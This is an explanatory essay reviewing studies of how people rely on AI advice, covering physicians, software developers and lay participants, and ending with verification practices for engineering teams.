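On average, people working with AI do worse than the better of the two would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, mostly with systems older than today's language models. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, so if the standard deviation is ten points, a g of 0.5 means a gap of five points.

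People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), pairs did better than the stronger partner when that was the person (g = 0.46) and worse when it was the AI (g = −0.54). *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that pairs tended to do worse than the stronger partner at making decisions and better at creating content, and that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken by themselves, showed no overall effect.

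Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, covering 420 papers, almost all of them new to the sample. People with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Newer models have not removed the problem. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one job.

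AI agents did almost all the work for this analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at three stages and had an agent from a different model family check more, although models from different families can make the same errors. The results closely match the researchers' earlier analysis, which makes a serious mistake in the overall pattern less likely.

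The better partner is also a hard standard to beat, because researchers identify it after seeing the results. Suppose the person and the AI are equally good, and chance shifts each one's average by about 0.2 standard deviations. Whichever does better will look, on average, 0.11 standard deviations better than it is. That could explain a small shortfall in a small experiment, but not a g of −0.35.

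### Why a stronger AI is harder to beat

The switching and holding rates show why it matters who is stronger. Let A be the number of questions that only the AI gets right, H the number that only the person gets right, s the switching rate and h the holding rate. If people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it, the pair beats the person alone when

A × s > H × (1 − h),

and beats the AI alone when

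H × h > A × (1 − s).

Someone who favors their own answers can gain from an AI much weaker than themselves but soon falls behind a stronger one:

| Person | s | h | Beats the person alone if A/H is above | Beats the AI alone if A/H is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favors neither | 65% | 65% | 0.54 | 1.86 |
| Favors own answers | 30% | 90% | 0.33 | 1.29 |
| Favors the AI | 90% | 30% | 0.78 | 3.00 |

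If most people in the older experiments favored their own answers, that would help explain why human-AI pairs gained where people were stronger and lost where the AI was stronger.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, provide the numbers for a real case. They had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each about skin disease, then see an answer and sources from a research system called CORA, and then give a final answer. CORA used Llama 4 Scout, a model well behind the current ones. The researchers didn't plant any errors. The figures in the paper imply this breakdown of the 736 first answers:

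| Physician's first answer | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 473 | 48 |
| Wrong | 171 | 44 |

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's help, but CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, so they would have done better by copying it every time. They switched to CORA's answer in 64.3% of the cases where only CORA was right, and kept their own in 64.6% of the cases where only they were right. At these rates, physicians using CORA can beat CORA alone only if the first kind of case is less than about 1.8 times as common as the second, and here it was 3.6 times as common. Perfect reliance, which means choosing the right answer whenever either the physician or CORA had it, would have brought them to 94%.

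Other studies of doctors show a similar gap. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with a language model and 74% for those without one. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined trials of clinicians working with language models and found that they did not always outperform the model alone.

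### Doctors who kept their own answers

When people working with AI do worse than the better of the two would alone, they may have followed bad advice or ignored good advice. In *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026), ignoring good advice was the more common mistake. The paper combines six studies covering more than 300 medical professionals, who read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and three kinds of endoscopy images or videos. They answered before and after seeing the AI's advice. The AI was right 78% to 80% of the time in the five studies for which the paper gives its accuracy.

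The average gain in accuracy was two percentage points according to the abstract, but 3.5 according to the results section. When the AI disagreed with them, participants kept their own answer 72% of the time. They were roughly twice as likely to keep their answer as to change it when they were wrong and the AI was right, and at least four times as likely when they were right and the AI was wrong.

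Seven orthopedic specialists who read spinal X-rays were the exception. They took good advice more often than they ignored it, and their accuracy rose by about nine points, the largest gain of the six. But they read only 12 images each, so this is weak evidence.

Cabitza and colleagues also report an overall score for appropriate reliance, which averaged 28%. This sounds worse than it is because, when the doctor and the AI are both right, the case counts as appropriate only if the doctor's confidence goes up. Suppose a doctor is right on 75 of 100 yes-or-no cases and the AI on 80, with independent errors. They are both right on 60 cases, disagree on 35 and are both wrong on five. If the doctor was already fully confident on the 60, she can't score above 40%, even if she settles every disagreement correctly.

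The doctors may also have had good reason to keep their own answers. In the same example, the AI is right on 20 of the 35 disagreements and the doctor on 15. If she can't tell who is right in a given disagreement, always following the AI would get her only five more cases right in 100 than always keeping her own answer. In two of the six studies, the AI was less accurate than the average participant, so always following it would have lowered average accuracy.

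Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the topic found that people distrust and override algorithms even after being told the algorithm is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

### Physicians who followed bad advice

A randomized trial in Pakistan seems to show the opposite. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult advice from GPT-4o, now an old model. Half of them got its original, error-free advice. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the advice on three cases.

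| Advice | Diagnostic reasoning score | Leading diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|
| Free of errors | 84.9% | 90.5% |
| Errors in three of six cases | 73.3% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the sound advice worked equally well in both groups, the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, and the physicians lost an average of about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants in each group consulted the model. The loss was probably larger among those who consulted it, since the rest never saw the errors.

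The trial shows that physicians can still be misled by AI's mistakes after taking a course on AI. It doesn't show how much the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also had no group without AI, so Qazi and colleagues could not tell whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

The trial also couldn't show whether the physicians ignored good advice, because someone who disregarded the model completely would have scored about the same in either group. Comparing the groups measures only the harm from planted errors, so the result can't contradict the finding that doctors in other experiments more often erred by keeping their own answers.

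### How the design of an experiment can produce either result

The AI's error rate affects which mistake is more common, even when people behave in exactly the same way. Suppose a doctor is right on 70% of cases and has switching and holding rates of 60%. If her errors are independent of the AI's, this happens in 1,000 cases:

| AI's accuracy | Good advice ignored | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|
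| 90% | 108 | 28 |
| 50% | 60 | 140 |

The same person can seem too stubborn with an accurate AI and too trusting with an inaccurate one. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study ignored good advice from the AI, CORA, 61 times and followed its bad advice 17 times. Their rates for the two mistakes were almost equal, but CORA was usually right, so they had more good advice to ignore than bad advice to follow.

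Following a very accurate AI rarely causes harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 (2.3%) of the 5,264 readings by pathologists who used it. Under a strict definition, the researchers attributed 12 errors to pathologists adopting a wrong suggestion. Those errors make up 0.2% of all the readings but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. The 10% figure is the better measure of whether pathologists can catch the AI's errors.

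Accuracy also depends on whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's output. Those who see it first may never form their own opinion. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent (2026)* found that physicians rarely gave up a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong, but were more easily misled when its output came early. Answering first gives people an opinion to defend, and can also reduce accuracy. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a review of 52 clinical studies, found larger gains when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made an initial judgement first.

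In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters if physicians see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own, using 70 US physicians and a customized version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those who used only conventional resources scored 75%. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, but on final diagnoses and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher (95% confidence interval 1 to 16).

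This advantage may have arisen because the physicians' answers influenced the AI's, since they were included in its prompt in the group that answered first. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when the physician answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. People who want a second opinion from a model would therefore do better to leave their own answer out of the prompt, because otherwise the model's agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

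Planted errors can also fall on easier questions than a model's own mistakes, which tend to come on hard questions that people often get wrong too. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians were initially right on 73% of the questions that CORA got right, but on only 52% of those it got wrong. When a researcher plants an error in an easy case, nearly every physician starts with a correct answer that the error could lead them to abandon. Experiments with planted errors may therefore exaggerate how often AI misleads people in practice.

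Researchers still have good reasons to plant errors. At an error rate of 2.3%, they would need more than 4,000 readings to collect 100 errors, and each physician would see very few. Planting errors also lets researchers compare how people handle the same mistakes. The results give a reasonable estimate of how people respond to a given error, but they are a poor guide to how much harm the tool does overall.

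The conclusion also depends on what counts as automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found it in its purest form in about 7% of cases in a pathology experiment, and concluded that it was not the main bias at work. Time pressure didn't make this form more frequent, but seemed to make the resulting errors more severe.

### Do people know how much AI helps them?

People deciding whether to delegate a task to AI need to know whether it will save them time. The best-known test of this is a randomized trial by METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI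 for each task. When allowed to, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models.

Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still estimated that it had saved them 20%. Outside experts also expected AI to save time. Economists predicted a 39% saving, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

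The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took, both with AI (r = 0.64) and without it (r = 0.59). They could tell which tasks would take longer, but not whether AI sped up their work. This is hard to learn from experience, because nobody does the same task both with and without AI.

The developers were selective about the AI's code. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. The finished work was of similar quality with and without AI. Their mistake was to use AI on tasks they could have done faster alone. In terms of the rule for delegating, they underestimated the time for prompting and checking or overestimated w, the time the job would have taken by hand. They were free to ignore the AI on any task, so a developer who knew when it helped should have been no slower on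 average. However, some said that AI made the work less effortful, and they may have accepted a slower pace in return.

The trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues also chose a setting that was hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers knew things about the projects that weren't available to the model. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew better.

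The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new ones | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others. Developers who ran agents in the background while working on something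 else also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

These problems leave open whether developers still overestimate how much AI helps. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimate for the value of their work was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times what it would be without AI, depending on how the question was worded. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important, such as building an unnecessary dashboard.

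In retrospect, the median respondent estimated a 1.3-times gain in value for March 2025. The first trial was under way then, and experienced developers in it were slower with AI. Both results could be right, because the survey covered different people and tasks. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

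An inflated view of AI would matter more if it also made people check less. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers and found that those with more confidence in AI reported scrutinizing its output less, while those with more confidence in themselves reported scrutinizing it more. The survey can't show that confidence caused the difference, and less scrutiny may be sensible on tasks that the AI does well. Believing that AI saves time is different from believing that its answers are right, but an engineer who believes both and has tested neither has little to prompt her to check.

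### From medical cases to science and engineering

The experiments on doctors show that professionals with years of training still accept bad AI advice and reject good advice. Engineers are unlikely to make these mistakes at the same rates. In most of these experiments, each case had a known answer and took minutes (about 11 in Everett and colleagues' trial), and participants could do little beyond comparing the AI's advice with their own opinion. Engineers can often also test an output, which should help them avoid both mistakes.

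The finding that experts cling to their own answers probably applies least when engineers delegate work, because they usually have no answer of their own to defend. They are closer to the physicians who saw the AI's output early. But an engineer who asks a model to review a derivation she has just finished is in the same position as the physicians who answered first, and may dismiss a valid objection.

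Comparing a human-AI team with whichever partner does better alone may make collaboration look worse than it is in research. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did better in experiments where people and AI divided the work, which is how many scientists and engineers use agents. They call this finding exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways. They also found that people recruited from crowdwork sites benefited less from AI than other participants did, so results from crowdworkers may understate what professionals gain.

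Professionals also want more from AI than faster or more accurate work. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that measures of trust, reliance and accuracy often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians. Such measures would likewise miss the benefit to a physicist who rejects every formula a model suggests but gets an idea for a better one from its mistakes.

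METR's trials come closer to engineering, because the developers did their own work on their own projects. But they measured how long the work took rather than how often developers accepted wrong code. To run an equivalent of Chanda and colleagues' experiment with engineers, researchers would have to record what each engineer would have done alone, let them test the model's output as they normally would, and find out later which results were wrong, which could take years for a bridge or a new drug.

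## What makes reliance more accurate?

Warnings, explanations and training can change how much people rely on a language model. They make reliance more accurate only if they help people tell right output from wrong. A simple measure of this is the acceptance gap, which is the share of right answers people accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept.

Suppose an engineer accepts 90% of a model's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, a gap of 30 points. A stern warning might lower these figures to 70% and 40%. She then accepts fewer errors, but the gap is still 30 points, so she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The warning may still be worthwhile if errors have very serious consequences, but she will also redo more work that was fine.

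### Explanations and sources

Language models usually explain their answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether this helps. In a preregistered experiment, 308 US adults recruited online each answered eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI called Theta suggested an answer to each question. The researchers prepared its responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, and half were wrong. Each response came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

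| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The gaps are small or negative because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The effect was larger for right answers, but that difference could be due to chance. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

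A link gives people something to check the answer against, which a fluent explanation often doesn't. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. This difference may be because careful people opened more links. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the ones a model supplies.

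Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment didn't test whether contradictions would reduce acceptance of right answers just as much.

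These participants were lay people. The best evidence on sources for experts comes from a study of 46 dermatology physicians who worked with the research system CORA. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether each source CORA cited supported its answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct.

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched when only CORA was right | Held firm when only the physician was right |
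|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who judged that a cited source supported CORA's answer were much more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. The gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers was 12 points when they saw support and 26 points when they didn't. The study didn't assign citations at random, and some physicians may have judged a source supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

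The physicians were still reasonable to treat support as a good sign. Among cases where either the physician or CORA was right, but not both, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 where the physician saw support. The physicians may have read too much into the absence of support, since CORA was also right in 50 of the 75 cases without it. They ended up with the right answer in 40 of those 75, so they would have done better to follow CORA in all of them.

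A citation can also mislead even when the source is real and relevant. The engineer's model used the formula for a beam with fixed ends, but her beam was simply supported. If she looked up the formula in an engineering handbook, she would find that it is correct for fixed ends. To catch the error, she would have to check that the page describes her kind of beam.

### Arguments for and against an answer

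In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation. They gave high-school graduates math, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Acceptance gap |
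|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full text of its reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw arguments for and against an answer judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, and so did people who saw the full reasoning. The gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones was also just as wide in both groups. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw those arguments did accept wrong answers least often, which matters most when errors do serious harm. But with about 200 judgements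 per group, each gap is uncertain by roughly 14 points in either direction, so the experiment can't reliably rank the explanations.

The "false trust" in the paper's title is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation. The explanations therefore didn't make acceptance less reliable overall, although the one-sided arguments led people to accept slightly more wrong answers.

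The results also varied with what people knew. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem:

| Familiarity with the problem | Judged correctly with the answer alone | Judged correctly with arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the solution | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 64.0% |
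| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 56.7% |

These groups are even smaller, and none of the participants were experts. But a good counterargument may talk people out of something they know. An engineer would probably gain most from asking for a counterargument when she understands the problem but hasn't settled on an answer.

### When "I am not sure" is useful

A model's answers can also include a statement of its confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the probability that the model assigned to them. Users don't normally see this probability, which is part of the model's calculations. The 301 participants were US residents recruited online, and the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now old.

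Between a right answer and a wrong one, the model gave the right one a higher probability about 75% to 78% of the time. People who had read the model's usual explanations were more confident in the right one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write versions of their explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". In the cases where the phrase happened to match the model's own probability, people's confidence was a better guide to whether the model was right. But their own answers were no more accurate, because most of them didn't know enough to replace an answer they doubted, whereas an engineer can check one.

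An admission of uncertainty helps her only if it tracks error, meaning that the model is wrong more often when it hedges than when it doesn't. Take 1,000 design loads, of which the model gets 20 wrong, and suppose that it hedges on 100 of them:

| | Errors in the 100 hedged answers | Errors in the other 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges track error | 16 (16%) | 4 (0.4%) |
| Hedges unrelated to error | 2 (2%) | 18 (2%) |

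Her three-hour check is worth the time when more than 0.75% of loads are wrong. If the model's hedges track error, she can check the 100 hedged loads and use the rest. If they don't, every load has the same 2% chance of being wrong, and she should check them all. A model that hedged on every load would be no more useful than one whose hedges didn't track error. She would need hundreds of checked loads to learn whether the hedges track error. If a missed error would waste more than about 850 hours, she should check the confident answers even if they do.

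Misleading confidence labels can do harm. In Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues' *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, 184 members of the public solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Each piece of advice had a label of high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles the label was well calibrated, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven it was the reverse.

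Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points with well-calibrated confidence labels and by two with reversed ones. Reversed labels led people to accept more wrong advice and reject more correct advice. Some of the difference may come from the puzzles, because everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order. The labels were also more extreme than a real model's confidence, which is neither always right nor always reversed.

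### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Other remedies change how people work with the model rather than the model itself. One is to have people answer first, so they can compare their own answer with the AI's. An influential test of this idea is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. They asked 199 online workers to look at photos of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, suggested what to replace.

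Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. They had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. Psychologists call such designs cognitive forcing functions. The three produced similar results:

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
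| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance but left overall accuracy almost unchanged. These figures imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 67% with a forcing design. The acceptance gap therefore grew from roughly 8 to 19 points. Overall accuracy barely changed because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a small loss when it was right canceled out most of the gain when it was wrong. A forcing design would be more useful where following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

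Everett and colleagues' trial with physicians, the closest test on experts, found no advantage to answering first, though the physicians' answers may have influenced the AI's analysis. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often found the most effective forcing designs frustrating or cumbersome.

An engineer who worked out a full answer first would use up most of the time that delegation saves. She could instead write down the sign, the units and a plausible range before reading the model's output. If she had noted that the beam should sag between 4.2 and 8.4 mm, the model's 1.1 mm would have stood out. This shorter method keeps what seems to be the most useful part of answering first, but these experiments didn't test it.

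### Disclaimers, highlights and hidden answers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three changes to a model's advice. One added a disclaimer encouraging people to verify the answer. Another highlighted words the model had assigned a low probability. The third left out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the model's argument.

The 400 participants, all US crowdworkers, answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone before seeing advice from GPT-4o, so the experiment didn't test whether answering first makes reliance more accurate. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was bad.

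| Version of the advice | Logic: good advice accepted | Logic: bad advice accepted | Logic: acceptance gap | Beans: acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 10 points | 19 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points | 21 points |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 points | 22 points |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 points | 0 points |

For the jars, the table counts advice as accepted if people moved more than halfway toward it. All three changes reduced overreliance on the logic questions, but highlighting and leaving out the answer also seemed to make people accept good advice less often. Only the disclaimer clearly improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. That result may be due to chance, because Bo and colleagues made a dozen comparisons of this kind, counting each of the three definitions of acceptance for the jars separately,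 and it only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.04). None of the changes clearly improved the accuracy of people's final answers.

On the logic questions, people's confidence also rose more after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the advice than after a right one. Feeling surer after reading a model's argument is therefore not a sign that the answer is right.

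Other studies also suggest that general warnings do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on how people handle false output and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how they used its diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention made people more skeptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of specific false claims. This is unsurprising, because a warning on every answer can't show which answers are wrong.

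### Drills with planted errors

A team can plant errors to find out how well its members spot them, as researchers already do in experiments. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people recruited at two universities use a chatbot to solve a quiz, summarize an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted falsehoods in the chatbot's answers. People who caught more of the falsehoods tended to read the task carefully first and edit text after pasting it. Those who caught fewer often copied whole sections and kept going back to the chatbot. Some doubted a false claim and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, but still accepted it.

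The study measured overreliance but didn't test whether practice reduces it. The evidence for drills comes from the visual-search experiments, in which bursts of frequent targets helped people find rare ones but also led to more false alarms. It is unknown whether similar practice works for code or derivations.

Drills are easier to justify as a measurement. They estimate d, the chance that a check finds an error, which people can rarely learn from ordinary work because nobody counts the errors that everyone missed. Suppose a team plants 20 errors in model-written analyses and its reviewers find 14. Their detection rate is about 70%, although with so few planted errors the true rate could be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If the reviewers also find seven real errors, a 70% detection rate suggests there were ten and three remain.

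This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Errors that a colleague invents are often easier to find, so the team should reuse mistakes that a model has made. It should also include sound analyses and count how many the reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before anyone uses the work.

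### Records of where a model fails

Unlike a general warning that a model makes mistakes, a record of its failures can show where it makes them. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people find errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three domains. Blanchard and colleagues call such targeted information promising but say the evidence is limited.

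A laboratory can use its own checks to describe where a model tends to make errors. Suppose it has checked 100 data-cleaning scripts and found errors in seven. The overall error rate of 7% gives no reason to check one script more closely than another. But if six of the errors were among the 30 scripts that handled mixed units, those scripts had an error rate of 20%, while the other 70 had a rate of about 1.4%. If the pattern holds, checking only the scripts with mixed units would find up to six-sevenths of the errors with less than a third of the work.

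The record has to include checks that found nothing. A list of memorable failures can't show whether mixed units cause more errors or merely come up more often. The team should also keep checking a random sample of the scripts it considers safe. Otherwise it will find errors only where it already expects them, and the record will seem to confirm its suspicions. One error in 70 scripts is consistent with a true rate as high as 8%. Each entry should also include the model's name, because a new model may fail in different places.

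The team can use the same record to test the model's statements about its own confidence. If they note whether the model hedged on each answer and whether the answer was right, they can see whether hedged answers are wrong more often in the team's own work.

### Practices for a laboratory or engineering team

Researchers have tested few of these remedies on experts. The strongest evidence from experts is how physicians responded to citations, but it shows only a correlation. The general warning was tested on medical students, and the order of answers was tested on physicians. None of these groups were engineers checking their own work, so a team that adopts the practices below should measure whether they help.

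| Practice | Tested or reasoned from mechanism |
|---|---|
| Ask for sources and open them | Providing sources: tested, on lay people. Opening them: only a correlation |
| Check that a cited source covers the case at hand | Reasoned, from physicians who accepted wrong answers with seemingly supportive citations |
| Note the expected sign, units and range before reading the output | Reasoned. A full first answer reduced overreliance among lay people but didn't raise overall accuracy |
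| Ask for arguments against an answer that the team can't yet judge | Tested on high-school graduates, with inconclusive results |
| Use the model's hedges to choose what to check, once records show that they track error | Reasoned. Well-calibrated confidence labels helped lay people |
| Record every check by type of task and model | Reasoned. Ready-made descriptions of an AI's failures improved reliance in one study |
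| Plant errors to measure how many reviewers find | Tested as a research method. As training for reviewers, reasoned |
| Use an independent second method when a missed error would be costly | Reasoned, from evidence that similar checks miss the same errors |

A team that can start with only one of these practices should probably keep the record. It adds little work to the checks people already make, and it shows which tasks need the practices that take more work.
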